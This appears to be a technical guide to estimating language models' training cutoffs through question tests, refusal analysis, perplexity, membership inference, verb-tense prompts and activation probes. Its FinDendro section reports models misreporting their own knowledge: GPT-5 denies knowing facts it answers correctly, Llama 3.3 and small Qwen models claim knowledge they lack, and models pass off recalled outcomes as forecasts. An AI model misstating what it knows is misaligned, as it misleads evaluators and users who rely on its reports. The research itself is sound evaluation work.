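A model's knowledge can decline even when the leaderboard lists no changepoint. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 has none, although its average fell from 0.20 for 2022 to 0.08 for 2023, 0.04 for 2024 and zero for 2025. The drop was too small to outweigh the penalty.

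Detecting a small drop in accuracy takes many questions. If a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 30% to 25%, the tester needs about 1,400 questions on each side of the boundary for the difference to be three standard errors. Adding easier questions about major events may work better, because accuracy before the boundary is then higher and can fall further.

A model can also show no drop because its knowledge extends past the last question. The tester should then report that the model's knowledge reaches at least the end of the question set. For Qwen3.5-4B, however, the tester should report that the test could not find a date.

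### What to report

Testers should report the cutoff date with an interval, the rule and threshold they used to get it (or the cost function and penalty for PELT), and the guess floor and how they measured it. They should also publish the monthly scores and the number of questions behind each one, so that readers can apply a different rule. Finally, they should describe the subjects, countries and languages of the questions.

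The model's settings belong in the report too. When Jia repeated his test at lower temperatures (a setting that makes answers less random), the date for one of the three models moved by four months. Running one Qwen model at three levels of numerical precision moved its date by at most a month. He recommends recording temperature and precision, along with the reasoning mode, whether search was off, and the version of the program that reads the answers.

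The report should also state any date given in the system prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that switching between plausible dates changed individual answers in every combination of model and task it tested. Only Llama 3 models lost a significant amount of accuracy. This happened when the date was far from their declared cutoff, mostly because they refused to answer. Changing the date can therefore change which questions a model gets right even when its average accuracy stays the same.

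A report on Plover could read: "The measured boundary is mid-May, give or take three weeks, by the midpoint rule. The latest demonstrated knowledge is from June. July's score is about two standard errors above chance, and we need to ask more questions about that month. We asked 100 eight-option questions a month about US news, in English, with search off and no date in the prompt. We assumed a guess floor of 12.5% and did not test a control model."

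## Finding knowledge that a model denies having

When a model declines a question about a recent event, its training data may have contained nothing about the event, or post-training may have taught it not to answer. Both cases usually score zero, but an evaluator needs to know whether the answer was in the training data. To find out, the evaluator can remove the option of declining, compare the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, change the cutoff date stated in the prompt, or test the base model.

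A rise in refusals alone can produce a changepoint. In Pęzik and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 out of 2 before February 2023 to 0.93 between then and December 2024, while its refusals rose from 28.7% to 46.8%. If every refusal scored zero, the questions it attempted averaged 1.75 in both periods, so the whole drop came from refusals. The model may have declined more often because it knew less or because post-training had made it more cautious about later events, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

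### Why an assistant declines

Developers train assistants to decline some questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this. Llama 3 wrote factual questions about snippets of its own pretraining text and answered each one several times. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, it wrote a refusal, and Meta used these examples to teach the model to decline questions it was unsure about. The model probably declines many questions about recent events, because it has seen few documents about them.

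*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that this training can make models either too cautious or too ready to answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measured the effect on 1,000 questions that models could answer from retrieved documents or from their own knowledge. A three-billion-parameter model trained with a method called Trust-Align declined 395 of them, although its baseline model answered 43% of those 395 correctly. A larger version declined 401, of which its baseline answered 52% correctly. Trust-Align teaches models to decline whenever the documents lack the answer, so these refusals were poor evidence that the models didn't know the answers.

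Later training can also make a model decline less often. *AbstentionBench* (2025) followed a model built on Llama 3.1 through the stages of post-training and found that reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers made it worse at declining questions it should have declined. Two assistants built on the same base model can therefore decline at different rates, and a test that counts refusals as ignorance may give them different cutoffs.

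Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. One circuit makes the model say it lacks information, and features that represent familiar people or things suppress that circuit. The model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model consistently made up the claim that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur naturally when the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person.

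Anthropic did not test dated events, but the mechanism could cause two kinds of error with them. The model may refuse to answer questions about someone who became famous just before its training data ended, even if it has learned something about them, because the person is not familiar enough to suppress the refusal. It may also answer questions about US inflation in months it knows nothing about, because the subject is familiar.

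### Removing the option to decline

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-pass test. In the first pass, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, it gets only the questions it refused, with a new system prompt that requires an answer.

Suppose Plover, the invented model, declines 60 of 100 questions about one month but gets 18 of those 60 right when it has to answer. If the questions are open-ended, lucky guesses are rare, so Plover knows much more about the month than its refusals suggest. But if each question has four options, random guessing would get about 15 right, which is close to Plover's 18.

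A tester should change only whether the model is allowed to decline to answer. Switching from open answers to multiple choice also makes the task easier, because a model may recognize a name that it could not produce unaided. Li and colleagues kept the same four options in their test of GPT-6 Astra and only added or removed "I don't know".

Pan and colleagues also measured how well refusals track ignorance. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two probabilities are unrelated. It averaged 0.48 for five open-weight models on questions from Wikipedia, so their refusals were an informative but far from perfect sign of ignorance.

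A more cautious system prompt makes a model decline more questions without making it much better at choosing which ones to decline. On average across five models, the gap in refusal rates between the most and least cautious of four system prompts was about as large as the average refusal rate, but the Refusal Index barely changed.

### Scoring possible answers by probability

A model can fail to give a fact it has learned even when it is forced to answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers from each of three open-weight models to about 1,700 questions, such as who someone's spouse is or who wrote a book. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

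If the software gives access to token probabilities, a tester can score the right answer and several plausible wrong ones instead of waiting for the model to produce the right one. Gekhman and colleagues used three such scores:

- the probability of the whole answer, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ for an answer of n tokens
- the same probability adjusted for length, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)
- the probability that the model responds "True" when asked whether the answer is correct

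Adjusting for length can change which answer scores higher. If a one-token name has a probability of 0.05, and a three-token name has token probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, the short name has the higher total probability, 0.05 to 0.036. But the long name has the higher geometric mean per token, 0.33 to 0.05. Testers should therefore choose the score beforehand and, where possible, use wrong answers similar in length to the right one.

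The knowledge score for a question is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. A famous candidate answer may rank first regardless of what happened, so for dated events the tester should compare the model's ranking with the ranking from a control model trained before the event.

These scores can still understate what the weights contain. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize correct answers from the models' internal activations. By the same measure, the classifier detected on average 40% more knowledge than the best of the three scores, from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced the right answer. The questions were not about recent events, so the gap may differ near a cutoff.

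### Changing the stated cutoff

Some models get their declared cutoff from the prompt. The standard template in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation has a system message that gives the "Cutting Knowledge Date" as December 2023, followed by today's date. According to Meta's *Llama 3.3* page, the newer model's format is fully compatible with Llama 3.1's. A tester who controls the template can change the cutoff date, keep the current date fixed, and see whether the model answers more questions correctly.

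*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose declared cutoff is October 2023. When asked when US President Joe Biden met China's leader Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that they had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The date had not become public until 8 November.

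The model may have learned the date from text written after the announcement, but *Pitfalls* cautions that it could have guessed. News reports were already discussing a possible visit by Xi in October, and 15 November may have seemed the most likely day. The answer also referred to a "planned meeting", which fits either explanation.

On LLMLagBench, the same version of GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions about events after its changepoint in late October 2023. It attempted so few that the test was unlikely to detect any knowledge of November. A better test would use many questions about unforeseeable events from November, with and without the later cutoff in the prompt, and give the same questions to a control model. It should also include events from after the model's release. If stating the later cutoff improves accuracy on those too, the model is only guessing better.

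### Testing the base model

A base model has not been trained to decline questions as its assistant version has, so comparing the two can show what knowledge post-training has hidden. Base models often follow instructions badly, so the tester can instead have both versions complete a sentence about each event, or score the same list of possible answers under both. If the base model does clearly better than the control on months where the assistant only declines, the information was in the pretraining data. If only the assistant answers correctly about an event, the information probably came from post-training.

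This comparison requires access to the base model, which developers of closed models rarely provide. The tester should also check that the assistant was built on that exact base model, because an intermediate round of training can add newer text.

Different checks often disagree about the same question. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six ways of deciding whether a model knows an answer, including its stated confidence and whether it picks "none of the above". For one seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, those two methods agreed on 54% of the questions in an academic test and 7% in a test of common sense. Shuffling the answer options also changed many verdicts. A tester should therefore repeat each question with the options in different orders, use more than one method, and draw conclusions about whole months rather than single questions.

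### FinDendro: comparing answers with claims

The benchmark in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, called FinDendro, asks models for facts and also whether they know them. It contains 2,226 dated US financial facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly values of economic series such as inflation, 540 month-end share prices, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Just over half of the facts date from 2021 or later, when the models' cutoffs fall. Each fact appears in three tasks:

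1. The model picks the right value from four options, or from "raised", "lowered" and "unchanged" for the interest rate.
2. Each option appears twice, once with a claim to know the answer and once with an admission of not knowing it. One version asks the model to recall the value and the other to predict it.
3. The prediction version returns with an instruction to assume that today is the last day of the previous month.

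After the paper's controls against simply repeating old values, 1,340 facts count toward knowledge. Random guessing would score about 27% on these controlled facts.

The paper dates the end of a model's knowledge by the midpoint rule, using the model's accuracy for 2015–2020 as the upper level. A model that scored 79% in those years would have a threshold of 53%. The paper dates the end of the model's claims to the last quarter in which the share of facts it claims to know is at least half of what it was for 2015–2020.

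| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing | Knowledge ends | Claims end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% | – | 2024 |
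| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% | – | 2024 |

GPT-5 knew far more than it claimed to know. It answered correctly on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, more than twice the rate for guessing. Its claims were still informative, since its accuracy rose to 95% on the facts it said it knew.

### How much the denials hide

GPT-5's 76% accuracy was measured on the 1,340 controlled facts, but the 38% it claimed to know is a share of all 2,226 facts, so comparing the two overstates the gap a little. The paper's other figures imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts, which makes the gap about 31 points instead of 38.

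The 61%, however, understates the problem for an evaluator, because it combines facts from before and after the boundary. GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of the facts from before the boundary, but got 75% of those right. It denied knowing any of the facts from after the boundary, and got 33% of them right. Even if it could guess 33% of the facts it didn't know, it must have known about 63% of the earlier facts it denied knowing.

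The denials may be partly honest. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 got 59% right but claimed to know only 5%. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then chose the correct option, $55.51. The options were about one typical monthly change apart, so a rough memory of the price could be enough to pick the right one. A model that can't recall the price to the cent has some reason to say it doesn't know. The distinction matters little to an evaluator, because even a rough memory of the outcome spoils a test of forecasting.

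Some researchers rely on such denials. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) needed news events that GPT-4o mini knew nothing about. It asked the model about 20 events and excluded the 12 that the model reported knowing reliably, but acknowledged that this relied on the model's own reports. FinDendro did not test GPT-4o mini, but it did test the larger GPT-4o. Among the facts GPT-4o denied knowing, it got 37% of those from before its boundary right, compared with 32% of those from after it, so its denials were nearly safe to rely on. For GPT-5, the same filter would keep many facts that the model knows.

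### What a date in the prompt changes

FinDendro's third task tests whether telling a model to answer as of a past date makes it ignore what it learned later. The instruction reduced the share of facts GPT-5 claimed to know from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Llama 3.3's claims fell from 63% to zero and GPT-4o's from 33% to 4%, again with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%.

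The instruction asks the model to answer as if it did not yet know the outcome, so it should claim knowledge less often. If it had also set aside its later knowledge, its accuracy should have fallen too. For facts from before its boundary, GPT-5 presented 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. For facts from after the boundary, its accuracy was 39%. A forecasting test that counted these answers as real predictions would greatly overrate the model.

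### What the 33% after the boundary means

GPT-5 scored 33% on the 231 controlled facts from after its boundary, which is six points, or about two standard errors, above the rate for guessing. The model may have inferred some answers from trends, since the controls remove only the simplest way of doing so. Or its training data may have included some text from after September 2024, but too little to keep its accuracy above the threshold.

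The 39% score in the dated task is for the same 231 facts. The prompt gave GPT-5 no new information about them, so inference explains the higher score better than memory does, although chance could explain part of the difference.

A direct check would use only facts from after GPT-5's release in August 2025, since these cannot have been in its training data. If accuracy stayed at 33%, the model would be inferring the answers. If it dropped to 27%, it would be more likely that the model had seen some of the earlier facts in training. The sample has only about 125 facts from after the release, too few to distinguish 33% from 27%. But the paper drew its sample from a pool of 20,972 facts, about 800 of which date from after August 2025. Roughly half of those 800 should pass the controls, enough for a better test.

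Until someone runs that test, GPT-5's boundary in the third quarter of 2024 does not show that the model was trained on nothing later. Setting the threshold a third of the way up from guessing, instead of halfway, moved the boundary by at most one calendar quarter.

### When claims outlast knowledge

Models can also claim knowledge they don't have. Llama 3.3's accuracy on FinDendro fell towards chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming to know the facts until early 2023, seven quarters later. It also claimed to know 22% of the controlled facts from after its boundary. The two small Qwen models were close to chance for the whole period, yet they claimed to know about 70% of the facts until 2024.

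The gap for Llama 3.3 was six to seven quarters with either threshold. GPT-4o's gap was one quarter with the higher threshold and six with the lower, so the results don't show how long its claims outlasted its knowledge.

A tester who dates a model's knowledge by its claims could therefore choose a date that is much too late.

### Three dates for Llama 3.3

Llama 3.3 70B appears to have a different cutoff in each kind of evidence.

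| Evidence | Date |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on FinDendro's financial facts | Second quarter of 2021 |
| Changepoints on LLMLagBench's news questions | February and September 2023 |
| Declared cutoff | December 2023 |

Refusals can't explain why the news boundary is later than the financial one. On LLMLagBench, the model declined 96% of the questions about events after September 2023, but those refusals could only make its knowledge of news seem to end too early. FinDendro's first task required an answer, so refusals could not have lowered the model's score. The gap more likely reflects the difference between recalling major events and exact figures.

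The type of question can matter even within economics. Jia asked Llama 3.1 70B for the direction of economic outcomes rather than their exact values. On LLMLagBench, that model has changepoints in the same two months as Llama 3.3, but in Jia's test its recall stopped exactly at the declared cutoff of December 2023. Jia's rule tracks how often a model gives an outcome and checks its accuracy only over the whole period before the cutoff. The December date may therefore show when the model started declining to answer, even if it knew later outcomes, especially if its prompt included the cutoff from Meta's template.

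A measured boundary is therefore specific to the subject and type of question tested, as well as to the model. An evaluator who took mid-2021 as the end of Llama 3.3's knowledge might use news from 2022 to test it on events it doesn't know, but the model averaged 1.41 out of 2 on LLMLagBench's questions about events up to February 2023.

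## Estimating the cutoff from text probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token of a text, even when the text is about an event the model would decline to discuss. Testers with access to those probabilities can use them to estimate when the training data ends, without asking the model any questions. But the probabilities also depend on the text's subject, style and length, and on how many old copies of a page the training data contained, so the estimated dates can be years too early.

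### Perplexity on versions of the same page

Cheng and colleagues estimate a model's effective cutoff for a resource by measuring perplexity on many dated versions of it. For Wikipedia, the steps are:

1. Choose about 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles and download each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. This gives 85 versions per article.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
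3. For each month, discard the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5% of the results (about 125 articles at each end) and average the rest.
4. Rescale the 85 monthly averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
5. Take the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff.

The third step removes accidents, such as an article that editors replaced with a redirect for a month. The fourth makes it possible to draw unrelated models on one graph, since their raw perplexities are not comparable:

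relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

Suppose that the base version of Heron, the invented model, has these averages:

| Version of the articles | Average perplexity | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| January 2024 | 12.2 | 0.4 |
| November 2024 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| June 2025 | 12.1 | 0.2 |

Heron's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is November 2024. But the rescaling hides the size of the differences between months. If the averages had ranged only from 12.00 to 12.05, the graph would still have run from 0 to 1. Testers should therefore also publish the raw averages, and resample the articles to see how far the lowest month moves. Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a spread of dates, because the low point is not always sharp.

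The next table compares the results with the known training data. The months for RedPajama and OLMo (Ai2's first open model, the predecessor of OLMo 2) come from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, which read them from Cheng and colleagues' graphs.

| Model | Wikipedia copy in the training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J | March 2020 | March 2020 |
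| OLMo | March 2023 | February or March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | June 2019 |

The method finds the right month for Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, three sets of early open models trained on the Pile. For the other two models, old copies of Wikipedia in the web crawls outweighed the 2023 copy. An evaluator therefore can't use an effective cutoff to tell when exposure ended. One who treated Wikipedia text from 2020 as new to RedPajama would be wrong by about three years.

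Cheng and colleagues repeated the method with smaller samples on RedPajama, OLMo and Meta's first LLaMA model. The estimated dates remained stable with as few as 100 articles, but the curves became less consistent with 50. A tester could therefore apply the method to small collections, such as a tax authority's guidance or a software manual, if an archive has dated versions. Pages that change less than heavily edited Wikipedia articles would probably need a larger sample, since fewer words differ between versions.

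Model size also matters less than it does for questions about events. Pythia models from under 500 million to 12 billion weights all had their low point in the same month, as did LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion, although the smaller models' curves were noisier.

Cheng and colleagues also tried three models with public weights but undisclosed training data. Google's Gemma fitted Wikipedia versions from roughly 2021, while Llama 2 and Mistral's model fitted much earlier ones. Outsiders can't check these dates against the data, and the researchers call them speculation.

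### Separate articles test something else

For news, Cheng and colleagues used 500 New York Times articles a month from January 2016 to July 2020 and measured perplexity on the first 256 tokens of each. News articles don't have monthly versions, so each month's average comes from different articles. Perplexity should rise and stay higher after the training data ends, because the data doesn't cover later events.

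Versions of one page have almost the same subject, so the differences in perplexity between them come from the words that editors changed and show which wording the model fits best. New articles can show whether a model has seen text about recent events, but their subjects, style and length may also change from month to month, and any of these changes can look like a cutoff.

The New York Times result has this problem. Perplexity rose in early 2020, when the models' web text ended, but the COVID-19 pandemic also changed the news then. Comparison with a model trained on data from later years could have shown how much of the rise came from the change of subject. Cheng and colleagues had no such comparison because their articles ended in July 2020 and they tested only models whose crawls ended in 2020 or earlier.

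Even new pages may contain little new information. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models predicted newly published text from several websites. Predictions got worse over time on BBC news but stayed about the same on new Wikipedia articles. The researchers had GPT-4o classify a sample of about 500 texts from the two sources. It labeled 92% of the BBC texts as recent and 98% of the Wikipedia texts as historical, such as a January 2017 article called "History of India". Stable predictions on new Wikipedia articles therefore don't show that a model's training data is up to date.

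Although new subjects make text harder to predict, changes in style can make it easier. Zhu, Chen and colleagues found that papers from the preprint server arXiv suddenly became easier to predict around March 2024. They suggest that authors had started to write more like language models, since the change coincided with a peak in visits to ChatGPT. The timing is the only evidence for this, and a change in the mix of papers could have had the same effect. Whatever the cause, a tester could mistake such a change for a sign that the model was trained on papers from 2024. It could also hide a real cutoff by offsetting the expected increase in difficulty.

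An article's length affects its perplexity because the first tokens have less context before them and are harder to predict. Suppose that surprisal averages 4 over the first 50 tokens of any article and 3 over the rest. A 250-token article then averages 3.2, for a perplexity of about 25, while a 100-token article averages 3.5, for a perplexity of about 33. If a newspaper starts to publish shorter articles, their perplexity will be higher even though the model's knowledge of the subjects is the same. Testers should therefore use the same number of tokens from every article and leave out any article with fewer.

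A control model can remove much of the remaining drift. The tester scores the same articles with a second model whose training data certainly runs later, and looks at the gap between the two. Because models split text into tokens differently, the scores should be per character, as in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*:

bits per character = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_N) / number of characters

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities of the text's N tokens. The next table gives invented scores for Heron, whose main crawl stopped in June 2025, and for a newer control.

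| Month of the articles | Heron | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| June 2025 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| September 2025 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| December 2025 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Heron's score and the control's both start to rise after March, so the articles had become harder. The gap between the two scores widens only after June, when the crawl stopped.

### Membership tests often detect dates

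Membership inference tries to tell from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. Texts that were are called members. Researchers could use this to estimate a cutoff by testing documents from each month and finding the last month with any members. Researchers usually measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

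Many early tests seemed to work because of how researchers had chosen the texts. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia text written before 2017 and its non-members from text written after 2023. A program can separate the two groups by their subjects and vocabulary without access to the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) did this with simple classifiers and concluded that the leading membership tests might not be extracting any information about membership.

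Two other papers support this conclusion. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that Min-K%, a test that scores a text by its least probable tokens, distinguished texts from different time periods but did not show whether the model had trained on them. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that it was hard to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, and suggested two reasons. A model usually trains on each document only once, among a huge number of others, so the document leaves little trace. Many texts outside the training data also share long phrases with texts in it, which makes the two groups harder to distinguish. The paper warned researchers to avoid accidental differences between these groups.

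A test that detects differences in when texts were written can indicate a false cutoff. If a tester compares text from before and after January 2024, the test may find a difference even when the model trained on both, and it may find another if the tester moves the split to January 2025.

Newer benchmarks remove the difference in dates. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models with public training data and saved intermediate versions. It compares text the model saw before one of these versions was saved with text it saw only afterwards. Both groups come from the same distribution, so a test that tells them apart must be detecting whether the model was trained on the text. For the same reason, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) recommends assigning documents to the two groups at random.

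In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members of OLMo 2's training data on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. They rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-word sequences appeared in the training data. As a check, they trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the words alone, and its AUC was within 0.02 of chance for every type of text.

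On these matched texts, the best of 18 membership tests, Zlib, reached an average AUC of 0.68. Zlib is one of the oldest and simplest tests, and it adjusts the model's score for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Results depended heavily on the type of text. The more effective tests averaged 0.86 on exercises from purpose-built mathematics datasets, but 0.50 on academic papers, which is no better than guessing. Academic papers are the most relevant case for dating a model, because the average dates of the members and non-members were only a day apart.

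Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones to measure the effect of a mismatch. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for plain perplexity and fell by 0.31 for Zlib. A mismatch can therefore make a test look much better or much worse than it is, and a tester can't predict which.

More computing power doesn't solve the problem. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) used one of the strongest known tests, which requires training many comparison models on different selections of documents. The test worked on models of up to one billion weights, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

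Pooling many documents is more promising, since a cutoff concerns whole months of text. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when testers combine evidence from several documents. A rough calculation can treat the scores of members and non-members as bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.58, the average for 15 tests in *OLMo-Detect*, then means that the two groups' average scores are 0.29 standard deviations apart. That gap is about two standard errors with 100 documents in each group and about four with 400.

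But pooling reduces only random error. If articles from one month score 0.29 standard deviations higher because of their subjects, pooling 400 of them will make that difference look as convincing as real exposure. A tester who pools documents by month still needs a control model.

### The verb-tense method

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* estimates a base model's cutoff without using dated documents. It prompts the model with "In [year] there" for each year from 1950 to 2050 and measures the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because English speakers also use the present tense for scheduled events. The estimate is the first year in which the past forms are less likely than the present or future forms.

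For Heron's base model, the probabilities might look like this:

| Prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| In 2023 there | 85% | 9% |
| In 2024 there | 66% | 27% |
| In 2025 there | 41% | 52% |
| In 2026 there | 15% | 79% |

The estimate is 2025. In the 13 base models the researchers tested, these five verbs accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average, so ignoring other words loses little.

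The estimated year matched the end of the training data for four of the models, was one or two years too early for eight, and was a year too late for one. The average error was 0.85 years, a modest improvement on the 1.15 years that would result from answering 2023 for every model. The training data of eight models ended in 2023 and that of the other five in 2020. The method did separate these two groups, with estimates of 2019 or 2020 for the older models and 2021 to 2024 for the newer ones.

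Adding a month to the prompt ("In [year] [month] there") reduced the average error to 0.75 years. More than half of the total error came from the larger OLMo 2 model, whose cutoff the method estimated as January 2029. The average error for the other 12 models was under five months. A date years after a model's release is obviously wrong, but a tester could not easily notice an error of one year.

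The method seems to work because the model has learned which tenses writers use with each year. The researchers counted the verbs that followed "In [year] there" in parts of OLMo 2's training text. The counts switched from past to present or future tense at about the same year as the models did, even when that year changed between training stages.

The wording of the prompt matters little, as long as it contains a year. The switch also appeared when the verb came before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in [year]". It did not appear when the prompt named an event instead of a year. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo 2 models favored the past tense, although those games took place in 2026, more than two years after their training data ended. The method therefore doesn't measure what a model knows about events.

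Estimating the cutoff from text probabilities is a useful independent check because it doesn't depend on the difficulty of the questions or a model's willingness to answer. But none of the 13 models tested had training data from after 2023, and all were base models. Testers who try the method on an assistant should remove any date from the system prompt. For Qwen3.5-27B, the estimate matched the year in the prompt 53% of the time.

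### Is the comparison with perplexity fair?

The same paper reports an average error of 2.71 years for Wikipedia perplexity, more than three times that of the verb-tense method. But this error is measured from the end of all the training data, and Cheng and colleagues designed the perplexity method to find the version of a resource that a model fits best.

For models trained on the Pile, perplexity gives a cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their data. The comparison counts this as a six-month error because it puts the end of the Pile in September 2020. It counts RedPajama's estimated date of June 2019 as a four-year error, although most of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data was that old.

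Most of the gap between the two averages comes from the newer models:

| Models | Average error of Wikipedia perplexity | Average error of the verb-tense year |
|---|---|---|
| Five with data to 2020 | 6 months | 5 months |
| Eight with data to 2023 | 49 months | 14 months |

The averages also depend on some uncertain dates. The paper uses March 2020 for three Pythia models trained on deduplicated text, but Cheng and colleagues found an earlier date for that text. For OLMo and RedPajama, the two papers give end dates for the training data that differ by a few months, though this barely affects the averages.

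The comparison is a fair warning against using Wikipedia perplexity to estimate the training cutoff, which the verb-tense method does clearly better. But it doesn't show that perplexity fails at the task it was designed for. A better test would compare the verb-tense method with perplexity on recent news articles, adjusted with a control model, since both would then estimate when the training text ended.

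Perplexity can give separate dates for Wikipedia, a legal code and a software manual, so it can show a user how current a model's knowledge of a particular resource is. The verb-tense method doesn't help with this because it gives only one date for the whole model.

### Four dates for Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B has a date from each of these methods, as well as from news questions and from its developer.

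| Evidence | Date |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia perplexity | May 2019 |
| Changepoint on LLMLagBench's news questions | March 2023 |
| Verb tense, with a month in the prompt | April 2023 |
| Declared cutoff | December 2023 |

The dates span more than four and a half years, but they do not contradict each other. The 2019 date probably comes from old copies of Wikipedia in the training data and doesn't mean the model knows nothing about 2020.

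The agreement between the March and April 2023 dates may be a coincidence. The verb-tense method gives 2022 when the prompt contains only a year. The March changepoint is uncertain too, because the model scored poorly even on older news. Pęzik and colleagues report an average score of 0.56 out of 2 before 26 March 2023, and after that date the model declined 81% of the questions. The last changepoint for the larger Llama 3.1 70B is in September 2023, so the smaller model may have recalled less of the same text. The March changepoint is also just a month after the cluster of changepoints in February 2023, and that cluster probably reflects the questions or the available web text.

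The three measured dates therefore give no reason to doubt Meta's December 2023 date. An evaluator who needs unseen material should ignore all three and use text from after the model's release in July 2024. A user who relies on the model for news should assume its knowledge becomes patchy by early 2023.

### Probes of internal activations

Another approach uses a model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers produces while processing a question. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a fact had changed since a model's cutoff.

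They built 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts from Wikidata, such as who governs Pennsylvania or who coaches a football team. They labeled a fact as changed if its answer at the model's cutoff differed from its answer in April 2026. The probe then computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations from one layer, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest.

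The year in a question could reveal the answer, since a question about 2025 is more likely to concern a changed fact than one about 2015. When the researchers used only questions about years after the cutoff, the AUC fell from 0.94–0.98 to 0.80–0.93 across six models with two to nine billion weights. Methods based on the model's confidence or uncertainty had average AUCs between 0.49 and 0.56, because a model can repeat an outdated name as confidently as a current one.

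A model can't have learned about changes that happened after its training data ended, so the probe must rely on other clues. One is how often a post changes hands. A formula that used only the rate of past changes reached an AUC of 0.71, but the probe reached 0.91 on the same questions, so it must have used other information too. It might have used signs that a change was due, such as a politician nearing the end of a term, or traces of text from after the stated cutoff, but the experiments don't show which.

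Elbadry and colleagues also compared pairs of models with different cutoffs on facts that had changed between the two dates. In at least 97.5% of cases, the probe score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff, for which the fact was out of date. This difference is partly a result of the setup, because each model had its own probe, trained with labels based on that model's cutoff.

A probe can't find an unknown cutoff because the researchers need a cutoff date to assign those labels before they can train it. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used the declared date of December 2023. If they had used the April 2023 date from the verb-tense method, a fact whose only change after April 2023 came before December 2023 would have been labeled as changed rather than unchanged.

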